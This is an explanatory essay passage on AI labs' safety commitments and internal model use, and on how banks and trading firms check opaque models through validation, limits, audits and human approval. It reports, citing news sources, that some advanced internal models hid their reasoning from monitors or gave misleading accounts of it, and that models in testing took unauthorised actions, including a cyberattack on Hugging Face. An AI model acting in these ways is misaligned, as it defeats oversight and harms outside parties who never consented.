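The laboratories are also heavy users of their models. A researcher can sensibly rely on an agent that fails more than half the time. Suppose a three-hour task takes ten minutes to set up and the agent completes it 40% of the time. The researcher then saves 62 minutes on average, as long as they can quickly tell a success from a failure. Failure is easier to spot in a program that crashes than in an experiment with a subtle flaw.

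Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for programming, other agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release Model 2. It explained that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to sell, so this was not necessarily a decision to hold back a dangerous model.

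Laboratories decide whether to release a model after they have already begun using it heavily themselves. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from its own, at least for kinds of misalignment that it knows about or that appear only in certain situations. Inside the company, a model may work on the code, data and tests for its successors, so a fault in it could affect them too. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This might catch errors in the argument, but it adds little reassurance about misalignment, since anyone who doubts the model will also doubt its review.

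Laboratories have sometimes failed to supervise this work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, highlights an instance disclosed in the August document in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. He also highlights how often Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model graded partly on its written reasoning may learn to write what earns good marks, which would make the text weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

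### Competition and safety commitments

Laboratories have published safety frameworks that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. Some of these rules allow exceptions in response to competitors' actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

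A clause like this ties the standard to the least careful competitor. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 8 and 8 out of 10, and one company drops to 3. The other two could then argue for dropping to 4, which would still leave them more careful than the first to drop. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was met.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writes that the policy's third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

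Flexibility has some value, since nobody in 2023 could foresee which tests would still be useful three years later. But a promise to stop is most informative when stopping would be expensive. If a company can withdraw the promise just before then, customers and governments learn little from it about what the company will do.

In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he believed had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for a Californian safety law. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and so raises standards for everyone. The strategy requires Anthropic to stay at the front, so the company has a safety argument for doing what is also good for its business. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to a particular decision.

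Competition also limits the time available for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with several months previously. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation speeds up known tests but helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

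Financial pressure grew as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both trying to convince Wall Street they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic has since gone public.

Laboratories have nevertheless slowed down at times. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level, and planned to release it broadly while initially limiting its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Cotra notes that both companies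 also reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. These delays show that commercial pressure is not the only factor in their decisions, but not that either company would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

### Employees who doubt their own companies' models

Some of the strongest doubts come from inside the laboratories. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Hubinger publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners but, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks.

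Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The Axios article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a misleading account of it.

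Some of Mills's sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several feared executives would put profits before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

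Mills's two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees, and worried staff have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not deny that the doubts exist. If the sources are right, the laboratories rely every day on models that many of their own staff do not trust. This is almost the reverse of the situation at NASA before the Challenger accident, where safe flights had convinced engineers and managers that the shuttle was safe.

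### The case for and against release

Supporters of release argue that laboratories learn things from real use that no test would reveal. A failure that happens once in a million tasks has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but would appear about ten times a day in a product that handles ten million tasks daily. The laboratory could then study the failure and correct it. This works well for frequent, mild failures that users notice. It offers no protection against a disaster too severe to recover from, and a misaligned model might attract little attention until it had the opportunity to cause one.

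The models' benefits are another reason to release them. People cannot use a withheld model to find a security flaw, write software or check a diagnosis, and delay does real harm even though nobody can name its victims. But some benefits do not require public release. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Some people whom Mills interviewed favoured keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and offering the public products built on them. That would create a different danger by leaving a few companies with exclusive control of the technology.

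Laboratories also argue that if they held back, less careful rivals would not. When a dispute over military use led the American Defense Department to stop using Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI announced within hours that it had a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). This is some evidence that rivals will step in, but not that they will be less careful, since OpenAI maintains that it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns.

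The argument about rivals can be true for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose five laboratories each plan a release with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all five go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%. Each laboratory can correctly say that holding back alone would only reduce this to 3.9%, but if all five held back, they would avoid the risk entirely. The argument is therefore at least as good a reason for a shared limit as for a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits, and Amodei has also called for slowing development at the frontier.

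Opponents of release object that the companies make the decision while other people bear much of the risk. Fortune reported that during internal testing, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C overall in its summer 2026 safety index. Both received a D+ for handling existential risks, though the index grades companies' policies and practices, not the safety of individual models.

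The Hugging Face attack is also a reason to doubt that withholding a model is enough. A laboratory that decides against release may keep using the model to write code and run experiments. Outsiders who might have noticed its faults would never get to try it, and would know only what the laboratory chose to tell them.

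## Which checks keep trust in line with reliability?

Trust in an opaque model stays close to the model's reliability only if somebody keeps checking how reliable it is and can change how people use it. Organisations rely mainly on four checks, and all of them tend to weaken when people are in a hurry or the model is making money.

| Check | What it tests | Who carries it out | How it fails under pressure |
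|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Whether the model suits its purpose | Specialists who did not build it | Managers hurry the review |
| Staged use with limits | How the model behaves while it can do little damage | Staff who run it, and automatic controls | Managers raise a limit once the model reaches it |
| Outside audit and incident reporting | Whether the organisation's account of its controls is true | Auditors and regulators | Auditors please the client; staff keep quiet |
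| Human approval | Whether a single output is acceptable | Operators | Reviewers get too many cases and too little time |

### Independent validation

American bank regulators wrote the best-known rules on testing by people who did not build a model and do not gain from its approval. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, is built around "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

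Effective challenge to a model depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a competent analyst finds that a lending model misjudges self-employed applicants. If her bonus depends on launching the model by June, she has an incentive to keep quiet. If she reports the problem but the head of credit can ignore her, she lacks influence.

Validators check whether the model is sensibly designed, runs as intended, and makes predictions that match what later happens. Opacity mainly hinders the check on design, since the other two require only inputs and results. The regulators also wanted banks to study overrides. If loan officers regularly do better than the model when they overrule it, the model probably needs revising.

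Banks cannot rely on a model's users to check it. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users tend not to question results that benefit them. For example, a trader will seldom question a model that understates the risk of his positions, though he will question one that overstates it.

The evidence that validation works comes mostly from individual cases, such as the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model, which found much lower accuracy than Epic had reported. A bank can assess its own validators by checking whether their work has led to changes in models or their use, as the regulators suggested. A team that has approved 200 models without asking for any changes is more likely to lack influence or not be looking hard enough than to have seen only excellent models.

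### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had validators and a risk committee in 2012, but its chief investment office still lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the trades the London Whale because his positions were so large.

The office measured its risk by "value at risk" (VaR), the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20. In January 2012 it was over its VaR limit and had a new model awaiting approval. The new model halved the calculated risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate's investigation.

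The new model contained a mistake that made risk look smaller. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that JPMorgan blamed part of the loss on an error in a spreadsheet formula. The spreadsheet should have calculated the change in a rate by dividing the difference between the new and old rates by their average. It divided by their sum instead, which is twice the average, so every change looked half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer was 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%.

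The bank's reviewers noticed that staff ran the model on error-prone spreadsheets, but they approved it anyway. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and might have overlooked flaws as a result. The employee who ran the model reported to its creator. A different risk model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but Insider Monkey reports that one of the office's risk managers dismissed this as "garbage".

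JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) records that the bank found the errors in early May and went back to the previous model. VaR for the first quarter averaged $129 million under the old model, almost twice the new model's figure.

Comparing the VaR figures with daily losses could have exposed the problem within weeks. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and a VaR figure is half what it should be, losses will exceed it on about one day in five, or about four days in a month of 21 trading days. With a correct figure, four or more such days would occur in only about 2% of months. SR 11-7, published nine months earlier, had also advised banks to test an adjusted model alongside the original before replacing it.

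The traders, not the faulty model, chose the trades, and a correct model might not have stopped them. By February the office had reached about 270% of what another set of risk limits allowed, and its head, Ina Drew, agreed to raise them. The bank had good rules and several warnings, but it lacked people with both a reason to stop the traders and the power to do so.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

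In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom in how they achieve it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
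| Use before validation | If data or other limits make validation unfeasible, with extra controls | Also for "an urgent business need", with attention to controls |
| Spreadsheets | "Particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic in spreadsheets does not count as a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

A VaR model would still count as a model in 2026, because it rests on statistical theory. But managers in JPMorgan's position could easily have said they urgently needed a new one.

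The new guidance is also voluntary. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law. Regulators now say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. There is a case for this change, since many bankers found the old rules too prescriptive and a small bank with three simple models gains little from a validation programme designed for JPMorgan. It will be hard to judge whether the new version is too lax until models come under strain, because a bank that has cut back on validation may look no different from other banks in a calm year.

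The guidance still covers machine learning models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as a neural network that scores loan applications. It would not apply if a bank gave the same decisions to an agent built on a language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems of agentic AI themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

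Examiners have since received more direct advice. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The OCC advises examiners to classify a system by the harm it could do and its power to act, rather than its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

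That is a sensible way to decide which systems need the most checking, but the framework doesn't require banks to do it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. The OCC prepared the framework with AI help, and a person reviewed and approved it.

### Staged use with limits and a means of stopping

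Validators can test only the conditions they think of, so many organisations also introduce a model gradually and limit the damage it can do. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) examines how trading firms do this. Their research group carried out 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. The firms usually started a new strategy with small sums and increased them slowly. The firms also had "kill switches", which cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

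In August 2012, dormant code at the American firm Knight Capital started running by accident and sent millions of mistaken orders. Without effective limits in place, the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute if the losses were even. At that rate, an automatic loss limit of $5 million would have stopped the system in about half a minute, whereas a person who took 30 minutes to stop it would have let it lose $307 million.

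Min and Borch looked most closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that has traded only with machine learning since 2014. Its system devises its own strategies. The firm monitored its trading in Chicago through two transatlantic cables, which the network provider had laid far apart so that one accident could not break both. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut them both.

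The trading system was in the exchange's data centre near Chicago, so it kept running normally. Staff could still monitor it with a slower manual tool, but the head of trading decided that this was not good enough and used the kill switch. The response took about 30 minutes. Staff then checked every order, ran a backup network for 12 hours after the main one returned, and reviewed how well they had responded.

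Other firms routinely stop a system that is losing too much money. Tyler Capital stopped a working system because its staff could no longer see well enough whether it was working. Stopping at that point is a better rule for an opaque system, since losses may appear only after the damage has begun. But the firm gives up the profits it would have made while the system is off, so people under pressure are likely to drop the rule.

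In 2018 the firm hired a law firm to simulate a disaster and the legal case that followed. In the scenario, the firm's strategies combined to set off a market panic while monitoring was down. Staff had to switch off some controls to make this possible. The lawyers judged the firm's protections "extremely strong", but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

Tyler Capital agreed to be named and had an interest in looking careful, but Min and Borch checked what they heard against internal documents and their own observations, and concluded that the firm's commitment was real. A single case cannot show how much safer such care makes a firm. A half-hour response would also have been little use in Knight Capital's position, although staff would probably have reacted faster to a system that was losing money.

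### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. He studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and identified two dangerous properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody expects or can immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, each part acts on the output of another so quickly and rigidly that people have little chance to step in. Safety devices may add to the danger by increasing complexity or making people overconfident.

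Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. In these "high-reliability organisations", people look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, monitor daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Tyler Capital's response to the severed cables fits this description well.

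Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Perrow's claim is difficult to refute, because a system that has run safely for decades could still have the accident he predicts. His opponents chose organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether careless organisations had the same habits. Most of their examples were also public bodies without competitors. A company that stops work to investigate a small fault may lose business to one that does not.

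Min and Borch think both sides are partly right about financial markets. Trading programs react to one another within millionths of a second, so markets are complex and tightly coupled. Careful firms can reduce their own failures, but their precautions can combine to make a crisis worse.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American markets lost about $1 trillion in value in less than half an hour. It began with a mutual fund's automated sale of contracts worth $4.1 billion. Other programs detected the selling and sold too. Delays in the New York Stock Exchange's public price data then caused many firms' systems to flag their information as possibly wrong and automatically stop trading. That was prudent for each firm, but it left fewer buyers and prices fell further. Some firms also had orders to sell automatically once a price dropped to a set level, and each such sale could push the price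 down to the level that triggered the next.

Regulators concluded that firms' pauses over suspect data did not play a dominant role, but later researchers argued that they were critical. Markets recovered just after a five-second halt in all trading on the Chicago exchange. A pause that applies to everyone at once may therefore calm a market, even if separate pauses by individual firms leave it short of buyers.

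Perrow's pessimism applies to some uses of machine learning more than others. If a bank suspends its lending model, its underwriters can decide on applications a few days later, provided the bank still employs underwriters. A coding agent with access to live systems is closer to a trading program, because it may delete a database before anyone reads what it is doing. Problems could also spread if many banks used one supplier's fraud detector. If they all switched it off on the same morning, each would be acting sensibly, but payments across the country might be delayed.

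### Outside audit and incident reporting

Outsiders can check an organisation that is too hurried or too hopeful to check itself. Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on their safety work, and one of the laws also requires audits. These laws apply to the companies that build the most powerful models, not to a bank or hospital that uses one.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
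|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The New York law covers developers with annual revenue over $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a news site about payments. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits. Until that requirement takes effect, outside reviews like METR's of Anthropic's risk report depend on the company's consent.

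The reporting duties will be useful only if staff recognise incidents and report them. In 2012 the inspector general of the American health department found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not regard the others as reportable. When so few events are reported, the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A hospital that persuaded its staff to report 28% of harmful events would appear twice as dangerous, although nothing had changed for patients. Similarly, a developer that reports more incidents than its rivals may have worse models or better monitoring.

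#### Power's objection to audits

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can reassure people without informing them. Auditors often cannot inspect the thing people care about, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then devotes its effort to being easy to audit. When something goes wrong, people blame that particular audit and demand more auditing, without asking whether audits can detect such problems.

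This objection is especially strong for opaque models. An auditor who cannot understand a lending model can still confirm that the bank has a list of its models, a validation policy and a signature on every form, but a bank could have all of these and use a bad model. At JPMorgan in 2012, an auditor would have found that reviewers had examined the new VaR model and a committee had approved it.

The quality of audits depends on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent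 other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment is strong evidence that audits can produce knowledge, but it relied on repeated measurements. An inspector can put a second instrument in a chimney, and an auditor of a lending model can compare its predictions with the defaults in a random sample of past loans. Nobody has an instrument that measures whether a powerful AI model would behave well in a situation that is new to it. If the Illinois audits only confirm that a laboratory followed its own framework, Power's objection will fully apply to them.

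### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve a model's recommendations is the simplest check to introduce, and often the weakest. The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include most models that score people's creditworthiness. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

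These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a limited safeguard, because people who know about a bias can still have it. In the experiment with planted defects, the programmers had read a warning about the tests' limits but still missed most of the silent defects.

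Professional training does not prevent overreliance on automated advice either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did considerably better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still chose the correct grade only 46% of the time, compared with 82% when it was right.

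In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, which is close to Power's complaint about audits. Green wanted public bodies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This test would be stricter than the AI Act's because it covers what reviewers achieve, not only what the system allows them to do.

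Human approval can still help when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, as merchants at the car-parts retailer did about new products. It adds little if the reviewer has only the same information as the model and less time to use it.

Human reviewers usually run short of time. A bank that makes 50,000 lending decisions a month would need about 28 full-time reviewers to spend five minutes on each, assuming each reviewer works 150 hours a month. At 30 seconds per decision, it would need only three. In either case, the bank could truthfully tell a regulator that a person approves every loan. The same problem would arise at Amazon, which reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

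Many companies already let AI systems act without routine approval. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. About 45% believed that staff used AI output without checking it, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who was responsible for a decision.

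The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey. Pogorelec does not name a sponsor, but the only executive she quotes on the results is the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy that would benefit if companies felt they needed help with AI. The managers reported their beliefs about their own teams. "Within set rules" could also cover ordinary automation that nobody would expect a person to approve, such as software that copies invoices into a database.

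In the same survey, 87% of respondents wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective controls. They could have both if their companies stopped giving everything the same level of review. A bank could let the model decide small, routine loans, have people review large or unusual ones closely, and recheck a random sample of the model's decisions.

#### Testing the reviewers

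An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. In airport baggage screening, software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A bank could add false applications to its loan approval queue, such as one whose stated income does not match the payslip, and remove them before paying out any money.

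Suppose a team reviews 200 applications a day and the bank plants two errors among them. After 50 working days, the bank will have planted 100. If the team caught 60, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The bank can then estimate how many real errors are getting through, instead of assuming that approved loans are sound. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should make reviewers more willing to reject a doubtful case. However, the method measures detection only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

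#### When several checks share a weakness

Several checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If a serious fault has a 30% chance of getting past each of four independent checks, it has less than a 1% chance of getting past all four. But suppose the validators test the lending model on data that leaves out self-employed applicants. The bank then sets its limits using the validators' figures, the auditor confirms that the validation took place, and the loan officers approve whatever the model recommends. The chance of missing a fault in self-employed applicants' scores may then be close to 30%, or higher. An auditor who draws a fresh sample of loans, including some to the self-employed, gives the bank a separate chance to find the fault.
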